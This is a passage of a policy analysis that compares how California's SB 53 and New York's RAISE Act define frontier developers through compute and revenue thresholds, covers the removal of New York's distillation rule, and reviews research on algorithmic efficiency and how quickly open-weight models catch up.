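The whistleblower rules do apply in this case. They are in a separate part of the act, in the Labor Code, and cover catastrophic risks from any foundation model a frontier developer has. If an employee responsible for managing such risks has reasonable cause to believe that the unfinished model poses a specific and substantial danger, she can warn the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

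It is less clear how long a company remains a frontier developer if it stops a training run before reaching 10^26 operations. The company will always have initiated the training, but once it gives up the run, it no longer intends to use that many operations. Since the act puts "intends" in the present tense, the better reading is that the company loses the status when it abandons the run for good, but keeps it if it has only paused. A company that completes a frontier model seems to keep the status permanently, because nothing it does later changes what it "has trained".

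A company can also form the intention after training starts. If it plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, the law doesn't cover it at first. If the model is still improving near the end and the managers decide to continue to 1.2 × 10^26, the company becomes a frontier developer when they make that decision, even though the run hasn't yet reached the threshold.

### Light changes to another company's model

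The condition about a company's own computing matters most to businesses that adapt other people's models. Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The result is probably still a frontier model under SB 53's cumulative count, but the firm itself used only 1% of the threshold, so it doesn't seem to be a frontier developer.

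The wording leaves some doubt about whether anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model must add the original training run to their own total. A frontier developer must have used as much computing as would meet the "technical specifications found in subdivision (i)", and that subdivision contains the cumulative count as well as the number 10^26. The state could argue that the cross-reference brings in both, so the original run would be included.

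This argument fits poorly with the phrase "the person has used", since the software firm never ran the chips that trained the original model. It would also make the phrase useless for finished models, because anyone who had trained one, even slightly, would satisfy it. This second point isn't decisive, because the phrase would still matter for unfinished runs.

Section 22757.14 provides better evidence. It requires the Department of Technology, in its yearly review, to recommend updates that keep the term "frontier developer" for developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". Lawmakers evidently thought a company could develop a frontier model without being at the frontier itself. The clearest example is a firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model, so the act probably excludes such firms.

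That still doesn't settle who is responsible for the altered model. The business groups had asked lawmakers to state that a developer's obligations don't cover models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The final text has no such statement, but it also doesn't impose those obligations on the firm that made the changes.

Because SB 53 counts only one person's computing, it may also create a loophole for corporate groups. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company then applies 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to it. The model's total is 1.4 × 10^26, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but has no such rule for their computing.

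Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate such tricks and note that courts have long had ways to deal with them. Company law sometimes lets a judge disregard the separation between a parent and its subsidiary. Labour law can treat several firms as one integrated enterprise, and banking regulators look at who controls whom. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be easy to spot among so few companies. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, so the two-subsidiary arrangement would probably fail. Two genuinely independent companies that shared the training of a model would have a better argument.

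### The revenue line

A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a company that loses money can still exceed the threshold. The act doesn't limit this to revenue from AI or from California.

An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, and anyone under the same control as the developer. Control can be indirect, through a chain of other companies. The act doesn't define "control", but its definition of an affiliate closely follows one in federal securities rules. Those rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, a contract or some other means. If a court used that definition, a majority owner would nearly always count as an affiliate. It would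 be harder to classify a large minority investor, such as a technology company that owns 30% of a laboratory and also supplies its chips.

Suppose a laboratory earns only $20 million a year from its own customers, but its parent company earns $80 billion. The laboratory becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a big enough training run, even if nearly all the parent's income comes from advertising or groceries. The duties fall on the laboratory because it trained the model, and the group's revenue only determines how heavy they are. Under the July 2025 amendments, set out by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, only the developer's own revenue would have counted, so this laboratory might have had no duties at all.

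An independent laboratory whose annual revenue passes $500 million becomes a large frontier developer only at the start of the next calendar year. Suppose it earned $300 million in 2026 and passes $500 million in August 2027. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the laboratory stays in the lower tier throughout 2027 and can release a new model in November without any summary of its risks. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and remains one all year, even if its revenue falls sharply. The act gives it no extra time after that date to write a framework, but it will have had several months' warning.

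Press reports of revenue can mislead because young AI companies often announce "annualized" revenue, which is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that brings in $50 million in December has annualized revenue of $600 million, but if it brought in $300 million over the whole year, it is still below SB 53's $500 million threshold.

In the last case, a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors and has $2 million in sales. Money from selling shares isn't revenue, so the laboratory stays in the lower tier no matter how large a model it trains, unless an investor with enough revenue of its own controls it. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, the full rules would apply to the laboratory once it planned to spend $1 billion in a year.

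The act's revenue test seems to measure the wrong thing. According to section 22757.14, the definition of a large frontier developer should apply to "well-resourced frontier developers", and a company with $5 billion in the bank is well resourced even if its revenue is low. The Department of Technology could recommend that the legislature add spending or funds raised to the test.

### What each tier owes

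The heaviest duty applies only to large frontier developers, which must publish a risk framework that addresses ten topics. Some duties that both tiers share are also much lighter for smaller developers.

| | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions | The same, with summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
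| Ban on false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and how the company manages it | About these and about the company's compliance with its own framework |
| Employees who raise concerns | No retaliation, and clear notice of their rights | The same, with an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates to the person who used it |
| Civil penalty under section 22757.15 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

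The smaller developer's transparency report therefore need not mention danger. A laboratory with $5 billion and no customers could meet the requirement by stating that its model works in English, produces text and code, and is for general use.

SB 53's penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so it has the same gap as New York's 2026 text. The business groups had complained that the September bill covered only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Their complaint was nearly accurate for the penalties, but some of the bill's duties also apply to developers with less revenue.

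Smaller developers face some other legal risks. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue a company in either tier, and the court can order the company to stop and to pay the worker's legal fees. Once the worker shows that the protected warning contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning. The state might also use California's unfair competition law, which can treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. The usual penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, so it would be a weak deterrent for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

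The maximum penalty of $1 million isn't much of a threat to large developers either. It is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest technology groups. The limit applies to each violation, so repeated violations could cost more. By September 2025, lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million.

### From $100 million to $500 million

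SB 53 had no revenue test in early July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a $100 million threshold for its hearing on 16 July, mainly because the governor's expert group had called training compute an imperfect way to decide whom a law covers, and because the committee wanted to avoid burdening smaller startups. The committee also noted that Anthropic had mentioned the same figure in a proposal for transparency rules published on 7 July.

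The first reason doesn't support the amendment very well. One of the group's objections was that a count of operations misses some capable models, but the July amendments required a company to meet both tests, so the revenue test could only remove developers from the law's coverage. A company's revenue is also a poor indicator of whether its model is dangerous.

By September the revenue threshold was $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't explain why lawmakers chose that number. In July the revenue test determined whether the bill applied to a developer at all, but in September it divided frontier developers into two tiers, so the change didn't simply narrow the bill. The committee explains the tiers by saying that better-resourced companies should have stricter duties,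 with a baseline for everyone else.

| Revenue of a company that has trained a model above 10^26 | July amendments | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | No duties | Basic duties, no civil penalty |
| More than $100 million, up to $500 million | All duties | Basic duties, no civil penalty |
| More than $500 million | All duties | All duties |

Only companies in the middle row benefited from the increase. Those in the top row took on duties they wouldn't have had in July, although the state has little power to enforce them.

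Anthropic supported the September bill and defended its treatment of smaller companies, saying they were "less likely to develop powerful models". That is a good reason to spare small companies in general, but it doesn't explain SB 53's revenue threshold. The threshold applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or started to, so every company in the lower tier has built a powerful model or is trying to.

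The argument about burdens is also fairly weak at present. At 2025 rental prices, 10^26 operations on H100 chips would have cost well over $100 million, and a company that can pay for that can also pay a few people to write a risk framework. The argument will get stronger as computing gets cheaper and small companies reach the threshold. But the lower tier will then contain more developers, and none of them will face the act's civil penalty for hiding an incident unless the legislature changes section 22757.15.

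## New York's RAISE Act: distilled models in, then out

The first version of the RAISE Act could cover a model trained with far fewer operations than the act's threshold of 10^26 if a developer made it by distilling a larger frontier model. Lawmakers dropped this rule in March 2026, when they replaced the act's definitions with SB 53's.

### The 2025 definition

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Hochul signed that December, a model could be a "frontier model" in two ways:

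- Its training took more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
- Its developer made it by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model that passed that first test, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes Bores's bill as inspired by SB 1047, and the first test is essentially SB 1047's. That test did not require the model to be general, so a large enough biology model would have qualified.

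The bill also adopted SB 1047's method of pricing computing at market rates, but it counted only the cost of "the final training run" and didn't define that phrase. Engineers usually use it to mean the run that produced the finished model, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. A company could also read it as only the last stage of training, which would bring the counted cost of many distilled models close to zero.

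The act's duties fell on a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A model that passed the 10^26 test had already cost that much by itself, so the spending test could exclude only companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

### How distillation works

At each step, a language model produces a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 7%. An ordinary web page contains only the word its author wrote. A student model that trains on the teacher's probabilities also learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake. The training software adjusts the student to reduce this error, added up over all possible tokens:

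error = −Σ p × log q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The error is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

An outsider usually can't see a commercial model's full probabilities, let alone its weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* distinguishes "white-box" distillation, which requires access to the teacher's parameters, from "black-box" distillation, which requires only its answers. In black-box distillation, the developer sends the teacher many questions and fine-tunes the student on the responses.

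Companies often distil their own models. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee the example of Gemini Flash, which Google distils from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster, cheaper option.

Distillation costs little partly because the teacher model has already been trained. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) found that a developer that needs only one student, and would have to train the teacher too, does better to train the small model without distillation.

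### Why the sponsors included distilled models

A distilled model can have most of its teacher's abilities but fall outside a law that counts only the student's own training. TechSpective's *Prudent guardrails for the AI race* (2025), which quotes Bores, presents the distillation clause as a way to close this loophole.

Distillation was in the news when Bores wrote the bill. Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025) reported that in January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said OpenAI had evidence of DeepSeek using OpenAI's models to train a competitor. Bores introduced his bill about five weeks later. Spoken Goods' *Meet the politician the AI industry is trying to stop* summarises an interview in which he apparently connected the clause with Chinese companies' use of distillation to get around American limits on chip exports.

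### How much ability passes to the student

DeepSeek published the best-known experiment the same month, in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company used R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, to produce most of a set of about 800,000 worked examples, then fine-tuned smaller open models on that set without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family with reinforcement learning alone.

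| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept about nine-tenths of its teacher's mathematics score with a twentieth of the parameters, and it clearly beat the model that learned by trial and error. This is good evidence for the sponsors' worry. But the smallest student lost most of the teacher's ability, and it did especially badly on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. A small model can apparently imitate a way of reasoning more easily than it can store a lot of facts, and helping with a biological weapon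 would require both.

It's hard to say how much of a student's score comes from the teacher, because the Qwen models had already gone through a long original training run. In *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025), for example, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples, with reasoning written by a Gemini model, raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50%. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to use what it already knew.

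An older experiment, however, found more limited gains. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but more careful tests showed that the students had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and improved very little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. Distillation therefore seems to pass on skills that the examples demonstrate, provided the student is already fairly capable, but it doesn't produce a complete copy of the teacher.

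### The accusations of 2026

In 2026 American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a much larger scale. Creative Collaboration's *The US just told China to stop copying its AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in February. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment, but the exchanges were split among three companies, which may not have trained on all of them.

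The federal government took up the complaint in April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes a White House memorandum on foreign distillation and a House bill that would authorise sanctions. By July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials were describing large-scale distillation as theft if it involved fake accounts or broke a company's terms of use. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as preparation for more export controls and sanctions.

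These accusations are evidence that rivals think Claude's outputs are worth taking, but the number of exchanges isn't a measure of how much the student models gained. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could do. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* also points out that developers mainly use distillation after the original training run, so a company that distils Claude still needs a strong model of its own to start from.

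### Problems with the clause

The 2025 text defined knowledge distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Each part of this definition would have been open to dispute.

In supervised learning, the model trains on examples that come with the right answer. Fine-tuning on a teacher's responses clearly fits. If the teacher instead scores the student's own attempts and the developer uses those scores as rewards, the method is reinforcement learning and falls outside the definition. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a method between the two, in which the student writes its own answers and then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. It gave an 8-billion-parameter model better mathematics scores than reinforcement learning did, with about a tenth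 of the chip time. Matching probabilities is probably still supervised learning, but a company could dispute that.

To count as a distilled model under the act, the student also had to be smaller than the teacher. The text didn't specify whether size meant total parameters or, in a mixture-of-experts model, only the active ones. And a company that distils a competitor's model may not know how large that model is.

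The phrase "similar or equivalent" is even vaguer. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model probably had abilities similar to R1's, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student probably didn't, but the text set no test or threshold for deciding. A model might also match its teacher only in chemistry, which is the kind of specialised danger Newsom had raised in his veto of SB 1047.

The clause also excluded models distilled from a distilled model, because the teacher had to pass the 10^26 test itself. A company could distil a frontier model into a medium-sized one, then distil that into the product it meant to sell. The final model would lose some ability, but the company would have no duties for it.

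The cost floor would have excluded even more models. At 2025 prices of $2 to $4 an hour for an H100, $5 million pays for roughly 2 to 4 × 10^24 operations. Even with 10,000 tokens per example and three passes through the data, DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter student would have cost less than $15,000. The student could reach $5 million only if "final training run" also included the original training of its Qwen2.5 base model. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb from the first section, that run would have cost about $5 million to $10 million.

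(R1 itself was far below 10^26 operations, so its students would have escaped anyway.)

To count as a large developer, a company also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A firm that distilled three models at $20 million each would have spent $60 million, so the act wouldn't have applied to it. A firm that distilled four at $30 million each would have spent $120 million and been covered. DeepSeek, the company that had caused the most alarm, put the cost of V3's official training run at about $5.6 million, so on its own figures it would have been far below the threshold.

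The clause would have mattered most for large American laboratories, which already met the spending test. Their more expensive distilled models would have needed a safety protocol and would have been subject to the act's ban on releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### How the $5 million floor moved

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it on 27 March, set no minimum cost for distilled models. The $5 million figure was in the definition of a large developer, which required at least one frontier model costing more than that amount. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates the next two versions to 3 June and 9 June. The 3 June version, also from the New York State Senate, kept the figure in the same definition. The 9 June version moved it to the definition of a distilled model, and both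 houses passed that version on 12 June.

| | March and 3 June 2025 | 9 June 2025 (signed in December) | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled models | Frontier models at any cost | Frontier models above $5 million | No special rule |
| Which computing the cost includes | Training | The final training run | No cost test |
| Test for the company | One frontier model above $5 million, and more than $100 million in total | More than $100 million in total | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties only |
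| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |

The change removed many models from the bill. Under the March version, a laboratory that had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations owed duties for every model it distilled from that one, even a model that cost $50,000. From 9 June, distilled models that cost $5 million or less were exempt. As with SB 1047's cost floor, more models would have become exempt over time as computing got cheaper.

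The June amendments also dropped a requirement that anyone setting out to train a model that would make them a large developer write a safety protocol first. The version Hochul signed applied only to a person who "has trained" a frontier model.

### The 2026 replacement

Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Lawmakers won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement to describe safety measures "in detail", among other things, but not the bill's original definitions.

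The 2026 text from the New York State Senate repeats SB 53's definitions of foundation model, frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It also counts later training towards the 10^26 threshold in the same way, so the same doubts about the wording apply. It no longer contains the two cost floors or the distillation rule.

The governor's approval memorandum doesn't seem to explain why the bill lost its distillation rule. The fullest extracts are in Berman and Oberfield (2025), *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. They contain her general complaint that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and a list of agreed changes, but nothing on distillation. The closest passage concerns models that an unaffiliated third party has modified. A developer reporting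 an incident with such a model may describe the limits of its knowledge.

Her complaint would have been a fair criticism of the distillation clause, which relied on untested "similar or equivalent" abilities. But the simplest explanation for the clause's removal is that she started from California's law, which had no such clause. The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

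City & State lists the switch from computing cost to revenue among the sponsors' main losses, because many AI developers have plenty of investment but few sales, and Chinese companies tend to have lower revenue. As in California, though, revenue affects only the heavier duties, and the old spending test would also have missed distilled models that were cheap to train. Bores presented the deal as proof that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

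The 2026 replacement requires a transparency report when a developer makes a frontier model available to others. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it for internal use and sells only a distilled student trained with 2 × 10^25. Oddly, the developer doesn't have to publish a report on either model, because no customer can use the teacher and the student isn't a frontier model. A large frontier developer must still have a risk framework and send the state summaries of any assessments of the teacher's internal use. A smaller one would not have to publish anything about the model it sells.

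The same student would have been a frontier model under the 2025 text, because its training would have cost $28 million to $56 million at $2 to $4 an hour. That text also defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use, so the company would have needed a safety protocol for the teacher before using it, even internally.

The 2025 text also transferred a developer's duties to anyone who acquired all the rights to a frontier model. The 2026 text has no such rule, so buying a model doesn't by itself make a company a frontier developer.

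Unlike California, New York can make rules to implement its act. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services could use this power to settle what counts as a "material" modification, but it probably couldn't bring distilled models back under the act, because the definition is in the statute. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend legislative changes.

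### Summaries of the wrong text

Several secondary sources on the RAISE Act describe text that is no longer law, which could mislead anyone checking whether the act applies to them. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a legal database, lists the act as enacted but gives the 2025 definitions, including the distillation rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's alert combines the $100 million and $5 million tests with the lower fines of the 2026 text, and adds a yearly audit that lawmakers had removed before the bill passed.

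Other summaries get the 2026 text right but misdescribe the text it replaced. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) correctly reports that the amendment removed the cost floor and the distillation rule, but its account of the "original law" includes the audit, the whistleblower section and the $5 million company test, which all come from earlier drafts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the old $100 million test as annual, but it was a running total. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) is more reliable on this point and states that distilled models are no longer covered.

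A version of the RAISE Act that uses the term "large developer" or a $100 million spending test is the old text. The current text refers to a "large frontier developer" with revenue above $500 million.

### The New York connection and the exemptions

The 2026 text covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit. A chatbot that New Yorkers can use online is presumably deployed there in part, so the limit won't exclude many commercial models. It could exclude a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in its California offices. If employees in a Manhattan office also use it, the model is arguably "operating" in New York.

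The limit may help the act survive a court challenge. Under the Dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, federal courts can strike down state laws that interfere too much with trade between states. The Future of Privacy Forum and MultiState think New York's express limit puts it in a better position than California. But Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that a state law doesn't apply outside the state, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

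Unlike SB 53, New York's act also exempts universities engaged in academic research. The 2025 text exempted accredited colleges and universities anywhere, but the current text, amended in 2026, exempts only those "in New York state". A Massachusetts university that released a frontier model to New Yorkers would not be exempt. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* both leave out the in-state restriction.

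The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the original bill, objected that a university's model could be as dangerous as a company's. It also warned that companies might move their research out of New York or stop working with its universities. The first objection is sound in principle, but few universities could pay for 10^26 operations.

The remaining exemption is for Empire AI, a public-private research consortium in New York. According to MultiState, the state gave it $90 million in capital grants in 2025. If Empire AI spent all of that on Nvidia B200 chips at around $40,000 each, the chips would take about a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations, running at 40% of their rated speed and doing no other work.

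## Does an operation count still track what models can do?

Now that New York has dropped its distillation rule, SB 53 and the RAISE Act both select models by the number of computing operations used in their own training. Newsom objected in 2024 that smaller and specialised models could be as dangerous as those above a size threshold. Later research mostly supports him where models trained with less compute match abilities that a bigger model already had, but it gives much less support to the idea that a new general ability will appear first in a small model.

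Most of this research measures general ability, such as exam results and coding, which isn't the same as danger.

### How fast the required compute falls

Better methods and data let developers reach a given level of ability with less training each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, first had to deal with the fact that a test that is hard for one year's models is often too easy for the next year's. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, using models that had taken several of the same tests to link the tests together. They didn't use compute to build the scale, but ability still turned out to rise roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

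ability = k × ln(operations) + b

Here k is the ability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the team compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in one generation differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so each year the operations needed for a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of

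e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is uncertain. One Llama generation alone implies a factor of 4, another implies a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The method also assumes the same rate for small and large training runs.

A widely cited 2024 study put the factor at 3. Suppose a developer trained a model in 2025 with exactly 10^26 operations. The table shows how many operations another developer would need to match that model later, at these two rates and at a much faster one.

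| Yearly factor | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

At a factor of 6, two years bring the requirement slightly below what DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024.

The fastest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line through only the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. In the median result, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year, while a weighted average gave a factor of 60. The author expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

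Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these and other estimates. Anson Ho, who wrote it and was also lead author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and some tune their models to score highly on well-known tests. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, probably between 2 and 50.

The higher estimates may be better suited to setting a legal threshold than to measuring scientific progress in general. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models to isolate the effect of better methods, but a distilled model below the threshold can also match a frontier model. MIRI's focus on the most efficient models makes sense for a legal threshold, because it takes only one developer to produce an equivalent model with less compute.

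In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect slower progress for people with small budgets. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and surveyed the literature on others. At small scale, the improvements together raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 100, while the 2024 study had estimated a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023. They attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The more important was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

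*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulating compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Gundlach and colleagues' result makes that look more distant. It is less reassuring about the 10^26 threshold, because a company training with 10^25 operations would already be working at a large enough scale to get most of the benefit. Their experiments also stopped at about 10^18 operations, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at either size.

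### What compute still predicts

Compute does much better at explaining how the best models have improved. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. It separated the effect of compute from the effects of methods shared across the industry, each developer's own methods, and factors specific to individual models.

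They estimate that ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69% if everything else stayed the same. Estimated compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the early part of their data, and GPT-4.5, the best in the later part. That increase alone was enough to account for the whole improvement in score.

Compute predicts scores much less well away from the top models. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even after controlling for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as many operations as one at the 90th to get the same score. On this exam, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations could therefore match a less efficient one trained with 10^26.

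However, the 32% figure may understate the role of compute. Most of the models are versions of 211 base models, and where a version had no compute figure of its own, Mertens and colleagues used the base model's. Differences in score between versions with the same recorded compute can only make compute look less important.

They also report that the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and then distilling the original into the smaller model. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 operations by the rule of thumb from the first section, several times as many as Flan-UL2 took. If those operations are included, as they arguably would be under SB 53's cumulative count, the reduction disappears.

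The study also uses an outsider's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, although compute remained the main driver at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues removed all estimates from that source. Another limit is that the study excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become the leading models.

Ho and colleagues included reasoning models and found a smaller role for compute. On their scale, the leading models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, and better methods and data alone would have provided about 0.3 of that. They therefore attribute slightly less than half of the progress at the frontier to compute, while the other study attributes most of it to compute.

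In either case, the largest developers have an advantage that small ones can't copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A company that has both the newest methods and the most chips should usually stay ahead of one that has only the methods. Distillation doesn't remove this advantage, because someone has to train a teacher model with the new ability before a student model can learn it. Arnold and Bernardo add that the models with the most compute are also the most likely to be widely used in new settings.

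### How quickly open-weight models catch up

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows roughly how long only the leading developers have a new ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which applies the *Rosetta Stone* method to newer data, was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

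Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't easily train for. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight. But outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which could exaggerate the gap on private tests.

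Strong open-weight models with published estimates have been trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, though an open-weight model could exceed that number. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026. xAI's Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, took perhaps 5 × 10^26 and scored 147.4. The error ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely, so the models were about equally capable.

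If the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, an 86-fold saving should have taken two and a half years. Grok 4 may have been inefficient, or Epoch AI's compute figure for it, which Epoch AI labels speculative, may be too high. But if the figure is roughly right, Grok 4 is a frontier model under both laws and Kimi K2.5 isn't.

Tests of hacking are closer to the laws' purpose, since the laws define catastrophic risk to include cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

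The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have always been closed. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, didn't change this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models.

This is good evidence that dangerous cyber abilities appear first at the leading closed developers. But AISI sorted the models by whether people could download them rather than by training compute, and closed models don't always use more compute than downloadable ones. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, so a leading model may fall below the threshold unless its later training adds enough operations to cross it.

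An open model can also be more dangerous than a more capable closed one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that nobody controls access to open models, that users can easily bypass their safeguards, and that they cost much less to run. Six-month-old abilities may be enough for a criminal whom a closed model's developer would block.

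### Specialised biology models

The evidence so far concerns general models, but Newsom also warned about specialised ones. Here his claim has held up better. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, has 40 billion parameters. The institute trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code:

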